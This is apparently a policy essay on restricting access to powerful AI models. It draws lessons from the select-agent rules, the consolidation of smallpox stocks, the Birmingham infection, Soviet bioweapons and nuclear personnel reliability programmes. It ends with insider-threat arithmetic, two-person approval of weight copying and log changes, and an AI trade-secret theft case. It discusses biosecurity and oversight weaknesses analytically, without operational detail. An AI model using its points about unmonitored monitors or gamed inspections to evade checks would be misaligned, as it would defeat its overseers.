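Some incidents go unreported when they happen. The Federal Select Agent Program (2016) reported that routine blood tests in 2015 showed three laboratory workers had been infected, though nobody knew of any accident. Klotz and Sylvester based their escape rate on infections of this kind. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that nobody knew how many times between 2003 and 2015 laboratories had wrongly thought they had killed a pathogen.

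Theft is even harder to detect, because someone can take a few bacterial cells and grow them elsewhere without removing a vial or changing the inventory. The absence of reported thefts is good news, but it means only that nobody noticed one.

Outsiders can't check much. A critic quoted by the Cleveland television station WKYC called the programme's first annual report "basically useless" to local governments and the public because it didn't name the laboratories that had had accidents or faced investigation.

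The absence of attacks is very weak evidence that the rules work, because attacks with laboratory pathogens are so rare. Suppose that without the rules there would be one such attack every 25 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would then be 41% if the rules did nothing and 64% if they halved the rate. Having no attacks is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the rules halved the rate as it is if they did nothing.

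A comparison with other countries doesn't settle the question either. Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new security law in response. It relied on its existing safety laws, which go back to 1900 and require scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have certain qualifications and a state licence. As far as is publicly known, Germany has had no deadly attack with a laboratory pathogen since then, but it had none before 2001 either.

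The United States doesn't even have a good baseline for comparison. No one had to register what they held until 2002, so nobody knows how many laboratories and people had select agents at the time of the anthrax letters. Some scientists have suggested that many curators destroyed their collections to avoid registering. If so, the law reduced the number of holders right away, but Morse notes that nobody has the data to tell how many collections disappeared or whether the rules were the reason.

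The rules clearly achieved some more modest things. Harris could not legally do today what he did in 1995, and prosecutors would not have to resort to wire fraud to charge someone who did. Investigators looking for laboratories that held a particular strain of anthrax could start from a much fuller list. Both changes are useful, and we can recognize them without guessing whether the rules prevented any attacks.

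### What research cost afterwards

Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure what the laws of 2001 and 2002 did to research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and divided them by federal research funding. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. Morse reports their results:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
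|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research was getting more expensive anyway. If anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have followed the same cost trend as *Klebsiella* papers, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

The rules shouldn't be blamed for all of that. Anthrax research received much more funding at the same time, and a field whose funding suddenly grows often produces fewer papers per dollar, even without new rules. Morse adds that the study didn't allow for the kind of research being done, the rising price of laboratory animals or the high cost of animal experiments under strict containment. He works for the agency that enforces the rules, but his objections are sound, and Dias and colleagues admitted that their data were weak.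 The fall for anthrax is large enough that the rules probably account for some of it, but how much is unknown.

The number of papers published each year on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after 2002, because funding grew even faster than costs. Dias and colleagues also found that new scientists entered the field, though many didn't stay, and that the work spread to more institutions. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Scientists interviewed for the study said that working with others had become slower and more tedious, mainly because of limits on sending samples and letting visitors into laboratories.

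About 40% of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research money to pay for the required security, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. At least two well-known scientists announced that they would give up the work rather than comply. Even so, 93.4% of researchers in a later survey agreed that the agents should be regulated, though many of them worried that an innocent paperwork mistake could damage their careers.

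The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that by slowing research on vaccines and treatments, the rules could also leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. If that happened on a significant scale, it would offset part of whatever safety the vetting provided.

### Pathogens that no one has to steal

Many select agents live in the wild, which limits how far registering laboratories can restrict access to them. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 reports from laboratories that had found a select agent in a sample. The bacterium that causes tularaemia, a Tier 1 agent, accounted for 214 of these reports. Anthrax accounted for 17, most of them from animals. Plague, which Harris had ordered by post, appeared in nine samples from animals and three from people.

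Someone with moderate training could isolate some of these agents from nature, although turning them into a weapon would be much harder. Casadevall and Relman conclude that the rules are most useful for pathogens with no easy natural source, such as smallpox, which no longer circulates, and Ebola, which was until recently hard to obtain in the wild. Morse concedes that for other pathogens the rules may have limited benefit and may even create a false sense of security.

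How much vetting achieves depends on how easily a person who is turned away can get the pathogen elsewhere. The same inspectors and FBI check can therefore achieve a lot for one pathogen and little for another.

### What carries over to software

Pathogens resemble software more than most dangerous materials do, because both can be copied. Enriched uranium doesn't multiply, so a guard can check whether any is missing by weighing it. Pathogens are still harder to copy than model weights, because growing them takes a laboratory, some skill and time, and they can die in transit. Weights copy perfectly, and anyone who has the file can send it abroad over the internet. An inventory is therefore even less useful for weights than for anthrax. A laboratory that gives up its registration must document that it destroyed its samples or transferred them to another registered laboratory. A company can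 delete its own copy of the weights, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

The developer of a closed model, however, has an advantage that the culture collection lacked. The collection relied on a letterhead to check Harris, and that check failed. His own account of his plans gave him away, but by then the vials had been shipped. A company that keeps the weights doesn't have to hand over the model, so it can review each request and close the account of a customer whose requests start to raise similar concerns. This is a reason to spend effort on monitoring what approved users do, and not only on checking who they are at the start.

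A register of holders would also work quite well for AI, at least while few organisations hold the model weights. The 1997 rule recorded transfers of pathogens but not the stocks that laboratories already had. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to keep careful lists of customers while nobody outside the companies knows which data centres hold copies of the weights. A register of holders would have helped the FBI after the 2001 anthrax attacks because investigators could identify the strain from the spores. They can't reliably tell which model wrote a piece of attack code, so after an AI-assisted attack they would depend more on the developer's logs.

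The FBI check carries over less well, because it relies on American records and the applicants for a model come from many countries. It is also slow, which is tolerable for a few thousand laboratory workers but hardly for the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic foresees. A restriction that begins with fifty partners can end up with more approved users than the select-agent rules ever had, and Ebright's objection would then apply to it too. The pathogen programme at least makes this growth visible by publishing approvals, refusals and incidents every year without naming laboratories. An AI company could publish the same information while keeping its customers anonymous.

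The largest difference between pathogens and AI models is how fast substitutes appear. Anthrax has always been in the soil, and smallpox has been gone from nature for decades, so officials' decisions about which pathogens to restrict tightly stay roughly right for years. A new frontier model is like smallpox at first, with no source outside a few buildings, but within months it becomes more like anthrax because someone publishes an open-weight model that can do much the same. US law requires officials to review the select-agent list every two years. On that schedule, some AI models would stay restricted long after anyone could download an equivalent.

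## What happened when smallpox was confined to two laboratories?

Smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated, killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The virus has no animal host in the wild, so after that it could realistically return only from a laboratory or a secret stock. The World Health Organization (WHO) set out to reduce the number of laboratories that held it, and by the end of 1983 that number had fallen from at least 75 to two. If having fewer holders makes a dangerous thing safer, the effect should be visible in this case.

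### From 75 laboratories to two

In 1975 WHO asked governments and 823 virus laboratories who had the smallpox virus. It also searched the medical literature for papers on smallpox and wrote to the laboratories that had published them. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication, reports 75 holders but states that the real number was somewhat higher, because several laboratories said they had none and later found some.

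Many of the laboratories that held smallpox virus were diagnostic laboratories that kept a sample in the freezer to compare with suspicious specimens. They vaccinated their staff and took few other precautions. In 1954 two researchers put a patient's scabs in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard and tested one each year to see whether the virus was still alive.

WHO couldn't confiscate laboratories' smallpox virus, so in May 1976 its governing assembly urged every laboratory that didn't need the virus to destroy it. Other laboratories could send their stocks to an approved centre.

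| | 1975 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories known to hold the virus (at year's end from 1977) | 75 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 73 laboratories that eventually gave up the virus, 57 had agreed to do so by July 1977. Eradication made this easy, because laboratories hardly need samples to diagnose a disease that no longer exists. The last few took longer. South Africa was politically isolated and feared that it would have trouble diagnosing an unexpected case without its own stock. It destroyed the virus in December 1983, after a member of a WHO committee had supplied non-infectious fragments of the virus's DNA, according to *Post-eradication Operations*, another chapter of the history. That left the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its stock to VECTOR, a state research centre near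 Novosibirsk.

### The Birmingham infection

On 24 August 1978 doctors in Birmingham, England, diagnosed smallpox in Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a university smallpox laboratory. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Health officials traced about 290 other possible contacts, none of whom developed it. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself while Parker was in hospital.

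More than three-quarters of the laboratories that gave up the virus had agreed to do so before Parker fell ill, but the publicity sped up the consolidation. *Smallpox in Non-endemic Countries*, also from WHO's history, credits the outbreak with reducing the number of laboratories holding the virus from 13 to seven in one year.

The consolidation may also have helped cause the accident. In 1977 WHO declined to make Bedson's laboratory an approved centre, and he agreed to stop smallpox work at the end of 1978. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, describes a rush to finish the work before then. In late May the laboratory received 22 more strains, and the investigators believed that one of these infected Parker.

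WHO inspectors had visited three weeks before the strains arrived and found the laboratory below WHO's standard. WHO let the work continue because it wanted the results, had helped to pay for them and knew the work would soon stop. In April it had written to Bedson that "the expected benefit of your work far exceeds the minimal risk". WHO told neither the British government nor the university what its inspectors had found.

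The university disputes much of Shooter's account. Britain's safety regulator prosecuted the university, but the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. Nobody has established how the virus reached Parker, but a laboratory is the only plausible source because smallpox no longer spread naturally. If Shooter was right about the rush, announcing a closing date can raise the risk until then. WHO would have done better to stop the work in May.

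### What the smaller number achieved

WHO's history lists four outbreaks that probably came from laboratories, all in Britain:

| Year | Place | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Liverpool | 1 | 0 |
| 1966 (suspected) | Midlands and Wales | 72 | 0 |
| 1973 | London | 4 | 2 |
| 1978 | Birmingham | 2 | 1 |

The 1966 outbreak involved a milder form of smallpox and began with a photographer who used the same studio as Parker. In London, a laboratory assistant from another department had watched someone work with the virus on an open bench.

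These four outbreaks allow a rough estimate of how much consolidation reduced the risk. If about 75 laboratories held the virus throughout the 30 years from 1949 to 1978, there were 2,250 laboratory-years, and the yearly risk of an outbreak was about 0.18% per laboratory. (Klotz and Sylvester's figure for US pathogen laboratories was 0.2%, though the close match is partly luck.) At that rate, 75 laboratories would almost certainly have caused at least one more outbreak between 1984 and 2026, while two laboratories would have had a 14% chance of causing one.

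The true rate was probably higher, because nobody would have noticed a laboratory infection in a country where smallpox was common. The number of laboratories in the 1950s is also a guess. Still, the reduction in accident risk was clearly large, and it matters more now than it did in 1978. Many adults then had some protection from vaccination, but most people alive today have none, so an escape could spread much further.

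Neither remaining laboratory has caused a known outbreak. This is weak evidence that they are well run, since even at the old rate of outbreaks there was an 86% chance of none. A better reason to think they are safer than the laboratories they replaced is that both had new high-security facilities by 1983, with filtered air, sterilised waste and controlled entry. It is also much easier to build and check two such facilities than 75.

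### A holder with a weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the international convention banning biological weapons. At the time it was greatly expanding its own programme, the largest in history, which continued under Russia into at least the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet Union was therefore secretly breaking the ban when Moscow became one of the last two places authorised to keep the smallpox virus.

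The Soviet weapons programme included smallpox, a fact about as certain as any in this history. Atlas and Clover, two American medical academics who commented on the evidence in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, call it "unquestionable" that Soviet scientists developed the virus as a weapon. The Moscow Times' *Vector Laboratory Probes the Secrets of Smallpox* also states it as fact.

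The details are much less certain, because many of them come from Ken Alibek, a former official of the programme who moved to the United States. He claimed that the programme could produce the virus in enormous quantities. He also said that it had deliberately chosen an especially lethal strain, according to a Los Angeles Times (2002) opinion article. Sergei Netesov, a scientist at VECTOR, dismissed claims of specially developed deadly strains as "fairy tales". Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, which outsiders can't check. Zilinskas, an arms-control researcher, points out that defectors and other scientists described only the supposedly civilian part of the programme. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger part in strict secrecy.

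The link between the 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk and Soviet weapons testing is an inference. The first patient had been on a research ship near a Soviet weapons-testing island about two weeks before she fell ill, and Alan Zelicoff, then at Sandia National Laboratories, attributed the outbreak to a weapons test. But Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* acknowledges that the historical documents describe no open-air smallpox test that year, and Atlas and Clover wanted more investigation before anyone settled on a source.

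Consolidating the smallpox stocks could not have prevented the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had begun earlier, and it did nothing to end the programme. WHO's inspectors checked the safety of the Moscow repository but had no authority to search military sites. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) write in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, tried to close the programme down, but that the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

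Cutting the number of laboratories that held smallpox from 75 to two worked so well against accidents because any of them could have had one. It barely changed the risk of a deliberate attack by a state, because hardly any of the 73 laboratories that gave up the virus belonged to a government that might have used it. It did reduce the risk of theft, since a terrorist could have stolen the virus from any of those 73.

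The end of vaccination made a secret stock of the virus more useful as a weapon. In 1969 WHO's advisers thought a large smallpox attack on countries that vaccinated regularly was unlikely. By the late 1980s no country was doing so. WHO's historians hoped that any state planning an attack would give itself away by vaccinating its people again, which is a weak safeguard against such a weapon.

### Stocks outside the two laboratories

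In 2014, staff moving a Food and Drug Administration laboratory out of the US National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus from about the 1950s. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that none had leaked and that tests at CDC confirmed they contained the virus's DNA. The vials had been there throughout WHO's search, and for 12 years after US law began to require laboratories to register such stocks. People had found forgotten samples in California and Tanzania as early as 1979, so the count of two laboratories has always included only known stocks.

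A forgotten vial is less dangerous than a secret weapons stock, because nobody is planning to use it. The danger depends on who finds it. The staff in Maryland reported the vials they found, but someone else might have opened or kept one.

Laboratory synthesis is a more basic problem for a policy of guarding stored samples. In 2018 scientists reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without starting from a sample of the virus. Nobody is known to have made smallpox that way, and doing so would take rare skill. But the work made it much harder to believe that destroying or locking up every sample of smallpox would put it out of reach for good. WHO's historians had written in the 1980s that biologists might one day be able to rebuild the smallpox virus.

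The same methods help defenders. WHO's smallpox research committee noted in 2021 that one country had rebuilt the Covid-19 virus from its published genetic sequence before the country recorded its first case, and the committee welcomed such technology because it could speed up medical work. As synthesis gets easier, safety depends less on who owns a sample and more on who has the skill to make the virus and how quickly a country could respond. The National Academies doubt that the United States could supply enough tests, vaccines and treatments after a release, according to CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*.

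### Should anyone keep the virus?

A WHO committee recommended in 1986 that both laboratories destroy their stocks. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*, a scientific review, recounts that another recommendation followed in 1994, and that WHO's assembly adopted it in 1996 and scheduled the destruction for 1999. The assembly has postponed the destruction ever since. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

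Supporters of keeping the stocks want to use them to develop better tests, antiviral drugs and safer vaccines. They add that other samples may exist, so the world could need these tools even if Atlanta and VECTOR destroyed theirs. Opponents reply that scientists already have the full genetic sequence and that manufacturers can make the vaccine without the smallpox virus. A review for WHO in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the stocks to be destroyed.

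Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that the superpowers were also under pressure to destroy their stocks together to build trust. He argued against destruction, but he also directed VECTOR, which would have lost its smallpox stock.

If scientists can synthesize the smallpox virus, destroying the remaining stocks would give less lasting protection but also do less harm to research. The clearest benefit would be ending the risk of an accident at the two laboratories. Destruction would do little to prevent a deliberate attack, because a state that wanted a weapon could destroy its declared stock in front of witnesses and keep a vial somewhere else.

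### What the inspectors see

Since 2007 WHO has had a mandate to inspect both laboratories every two years. The inspectors are independent experts, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight visits to CDC and seven to VECTOR since 2009. The schedule has slipped at times, most seriously at VECTOR, where the list shows no inspection between February 2019 and October 2023. The latest visit there was in November 2025. WHO (2026) reported that inspectors who visited CDC in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction, but identified areas for improvement and asked for a follow-up plan.

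WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that inspectors usually come after the laboratory has been shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, when they can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. But they don't see the staff at work. That was a problem in Birmingham, where a British inspector spent half a day in 1976, saw nobody working in the smallpox room and was told that only four named people used the virus. By 1978 a doctoral student who wasn't one of the four was doing the experiments unsupervised and had picked up unsafe habits.

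Even a perfect inspection of this kind would have missed the Soviet weapons programme, because it covers how safely a laboratory keeps the virus, not what its government does elsewhere. An AI company could pass an equivalent inspection by guarding its model weights well while its leaders misused the model. To catch that misuse, inspectors would need to see what the company does with the model, including versions it has never announced.

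## Can the remaining insiders be trusted?

An insider is someone with authorised access who could misuse it or pass it on. For a restricted AI model, insiders include the developer's staff, its contractors and the employees of approved customers. Restricting the model removes everyone else's access, so a larger share of the remaining risk comes from these people.

Restricting access can increase insiders' share of the risk while reducing the total, so a larger share alone is no argument against restriction. Suppose a public model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, with outsiders contributing 9 percentage points and insiders 1. If a restriction cuts the outsiders' contribution by two-thirds, to 3 points, the total falls to 4%. The insiders' share rises from 10% to 25%, though they are no more dangerous than before. The restriction would increase the total risk only if the insiders'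 own contribution rose from 1 point to more than 7.

As in the break-even test, the margin is much smaller when outsiders have good substitutes. If outsiders keep 90% of their ability to do harm, insiders in this example would cancel out the gain by becoming about twice as dangerous.

Restricting access may somewhat increase the risk from the remaining insiders. A spy doesn't need to bribe anyone for a model that is on public sale, but when only fifty organisations have it, each account becomes worth stealing. Approved people also tend to trust one another. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) observe that organisations with carefully screened staff, such as intelligence agencies, tend to stress their employees' loyalty. Managers may then assume that only other organisations have traitors.

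We can't tell from any of this how large the increase would be. The longest record of what trusted people do with catastrophic weapons comes from the US military.

### How the US military checks its nuclear personnel

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons, their command systems or nuclear material. It is meant to ensure that these people are mentally stable, competent and reliable, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), a site for people with security clearances.

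The process starts with screening. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, lists a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of the personnel file and an interview that explains the programme. At the time, screening included no standard psychological test and no interview about emotional stability, and nobody had to tell the doctor what the job was.

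If the candidate passes, the unit's commander certifies him and continuous evaluation begins. Commanders, supervisors, medical staff and colleagues watch for signs of trouble, as an Air Force colonel explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. Certified people also have to report on themselves. Whiteman Air Force Base gives the example of a pending divorce, which other airmen might not need to mention to their commander.

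When a problem comes to light, the commander can suspend the person or decertify them, which ends their nuclear work. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit for Congress, lists possible grounds including medical and mental problems, drug or alcohol misuse, crime, sexual harassment, security violations, unpaid debts and unexplained wealth.

In 2012 the programme covered slightly more than 12,000 Air Force personnel and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at their bases, or about three hours per person. An AI company could do that much work for its own staff, but it would have more trouble continuously evaluating its customers' employees, whom it never meets.

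### What the removals mean

Abrams published the Defense Department's yearly totals for 1975 to 1990. These are the figures for every third year:

| Year | People in the programme | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
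| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

According to GAO, the programme had shrunk to 10,603 people by the end of 2016. This was partly because the Air Force had moved its security forces to a separate standard, which covered another 36,464 people.

Each removal shows that monitoring found someone, and that the initial screening missed that person unless the problem began later. We can't infer from the removal rate how many unfit people remain. If commanders remove 3% of the staff in a year, perhaps 3% were unfit and the commanders found them all, or perhaps 10% were unfit and the commanders missed most of them.

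The decline after 1981 is just as ambiguous. Screening may have improved, or commanders may have become lax, although Abrams saw no evidence of laxity. He attributed the decline mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the roughly 66,000 removals over the 16 years, more than any other cause. Removals for psychiatric or behavioural reasons fell much less, from about 1% of the people in the programme in 1975 to 0.8% in 1990. The military had become better at keeping out drug users, but that is weak evidence of how well it could detect someone who meant to do harm.

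Commanders removed 1,900 unstable people from the nuclear forces in 1990. Abrams concluded that at least that many were serving at any one time, but this doesn't follow, because the removals were spread over the whole year. If commanders usually took three months to notice a problem, only about 475 of the 1,900 would have been unstable and still serving on a given day. An unknown number of others had problems that nobody noticed.

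The Bangor submarine base in Washington State had 1,024 certified people. In January 1989, a young Marine shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility. Over the next twelve months, two submarine technicians whose crews would fire nuclear missiles if ordered killed five people between them, and an officer who had held a command at Bangor stabbed two people to death. All four had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing wrong.

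There had been warnings. The Marine had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. People knew that one of the technicians drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he was a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. These cases are quite good evidence that people don't report their colleagues. They are poor evidence about unauthorised launches, because none of the four misused a nuclear weapon, and a base with 5,000 servicemen will have some violence whatever the screening.

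Insiders are less likely to report misconduct if they are involved themselves. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into drug use, and the case eventually implicated nearly 100 officers. Air Force leaders partly blamed pressure to score 100% when 90% was enough to pass.

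The defense secretary ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces that year. GAO reports that the reviews found the reliability programmes too complex, and inspections so frequent and intrusive that units put more effort into preparing for them than into making sure their people were reliable. Inspectors have since spent less time auditing records and more time asking staff how they would handle particular situations. An AI company that has to prove it vets its staff could easily repeat the original mistake, because it is easier to show an auditor that the records are complete than that the employees are trustworthy.

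### Trusted people who did harm

Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to Bunn and Sagan. In 1992, for example, Leonid Smirnov took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had worked for many years. Guards themselves committed 41% of the insider thefts in a database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

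Bunn and Sagan also describe how two bodyguards murdered Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, in 1984. She had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, and officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. She refused, because she could hardly claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. Both of the guards who shot her were Sikh, and one was her personal favourite. Moving all the Sikh guards might have saved her life, but most of them were presumably loyal. The US government's ban in June on foreign nationals using Anthropic's models similarly screened people by group, and it excluded a great many harmless people.

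Organizations can fail to act on even blatant warnings about insiders. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors for years, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing him would have been a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to move to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he was writing to a terrorist, but each thought the other was watching his messages. According to Gustavson in *NTI Seminar*, Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, put question marks beside mental-health questions on his clearance forms, and nobody followed up.

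Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, worked in FBI counterintelligence and could therefore search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. Employees who run the monitoring at an AI company are in a similar position, and they are unlikely to be monitored themselves.

Bunn and Sagan set out to collect failures, so their cases can't show how often insiders cause harm. The same problem affects a study they cite on computer sabotage, in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. To know how useful such worries are as a warning, an employer would also need to know how many harmless employees worry their colleagues.

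### Looking for ten people in 10,000

Suppose ten of 10,000 employees are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag nine of the ten, along with about 500 of the other 9,990. Fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be dangerous, even though the test seems accurate, because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones 999 to one.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a study by the research arm of the US National Academies, gives a similar example for the lie detector. It comes from an earlier Council study and also involves ten spies among 10,000 government employees. An examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to spare most loyal staff:

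| Test | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9 of 10 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| Lie detector, sensitive setting | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lie detector, strict setting | 2 of 10 | About 40 | 5% |

Screening can still be useful despite this arithmetic. An employer who turned away all 509 people flagged in the first example would remove 90% of the danger but also lose 5% of the harmless staff. That could be worthwhile for a company choosing customers from many applicants, but it is a bad choice for a laboratory that needs one of the few experts in a field. It is even worse for the expert, whose career may not recover.

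Investigating the flagged people further also helps. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about eight dangerous people and 25 harmless ones flagged, so roughly one in four would be dangerous. But real follow-up checks often use the same records as the first check, and someone who can fool one examiner may well fool another.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can reliably identify the rare person who might misuse a pathogen or a model. The National Research Council says this would take extremely accurate tests, which do not exist. The FBI's check on people who handle select agents had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, and 22 of the 58 people who appealed won. The Council could not tell whether the low rejection rate meant that the check was too lax or that laboratories had already weeded out unsuitable people.

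The Council considered adding more checks. The FBI did not look at applicants' finances, which investigators normally check for a security clearance, and it took applicants' word about current drug use. The Council found too little information to say that drug tests would significantly reduce the threat from insiders. That fits the nuclear figures, where drug testing greatly changed the number of removals but did not show whether any of the people removed were dangerous.

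Screening can also do harm. A company that tests applicants for honesty may decide it no longer needs cameras, and theft may then go up. The Council also reports a worry among specialists that an intrusive or unfair process could make successful applicants resentful, though it found no clear evidence that this affects how they behave later.

### Can more guards make a site less safe?

If screening can't find a dangerous insider, an organisation might add more guards. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warns that this can backfire at nuclear sites. Any new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect others to be watching, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

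Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how much each newcomer weakens the others. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's individual chance. Bunn tried reducing everyone's chance by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. The chance that at least one guard stops the attack works out as follows:

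| Number of guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A small change in the assumption shifts the result from disaster to near-perfect security. Bunn found his own versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the sixth guard makes the rest useless. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But a simulation can't establish how strong the effects are at a real site. Bunn suggested measuring them in mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already hold.

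Insiders can rig those tests. Bunn and Sagan report that for years the managers of the guard force at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. The guard company earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its excellent results.

Bunn also pointed out that a traitor matters less in a large force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but with twenty guards the betrayal would make little difference. Adding people is therefore dangerous mainly when one person could cause the disaster alone.

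### Requiring two people

Despite Bangor and Malmstrom, nobody is known to have stolen a US nuclear weapon or set one off without orders. The yearly totals for 1975 to 1990 add up to about 1.65 million person-years in the programme. With no such event in that time, the average rate was below about one per 550,000 person-years, with 95% confidence. Below that rate, 1,000 insiders would create less than a 0.2% chance of catastrophe a year.

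Some of the credit must go to honest staff. But commanders were removing thousands of people from the programme every year, so the programme can't have depended on everyone being reliable. Nuclear weapons also have locks, and a two-person rule requires at least two people to be present wherever one person could cause a catastrophe. Bunn writes that the Russian forces guarding nuclear weapons require three.

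The two-person rule reduces the number of people who can act alone without reducing the number who have access. In the earlier example, 1,000 independent actors each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which created a combined risk of 63%. If the same people were put in 500 fixed pairs and both members had to agree, the annual risk would fall to 0.05%, assuming their intentions were independent, which is lower than any realistic cut in staff would achieve.

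The true gain is smaller because insiders can persuade others to join them. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders. In 1998, a group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. If one in ten of the would-be offenders in the example could recruit a partner, the yearly risk would be about 9.5%, which is still far below 63% but almost 200 times the figure for independent pairs.

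Criminals can also force people to cooperate. The Northern Bank in Belfast needed two managers to open its vault. In 2004, robbers took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part, but a court acquitted him. If the kidnapping was genuine, no background check could have prevented the robbery, since both men were loyal until someone threatened their families. The fewer people who can unlock a restricted model, the easier it is for a gang or a foreign government to work out whose families to threaten.

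Beyond some point, cutting the number of people with access increases the number who work alone, because the group becomes too small to follow a two-person rule. Bunn notes that a very small guard force may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. Similarly, a company that let only three engineers access its model weights would need two of them available at all hours, and would be tempted to make exceptions.

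AI companies could require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, or any change to its filters and logs. Two-person approval is harder to apply to ordinary use. A security engineer with approved access types thousands of requests alone, and if a colleague had to confirm each one, the model would be useless for most work. The practical alternative is to have someone else review the logs, but that may happen only after the damage is done.

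### Insiders at AI companies

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, including information about AI chips and supercomputing. He wasn't especially careful. Prosecutors said he had uploaded the material to his personal account on Google's own cloud service. In 2023, while still working for Google, he founded an AI company in China.

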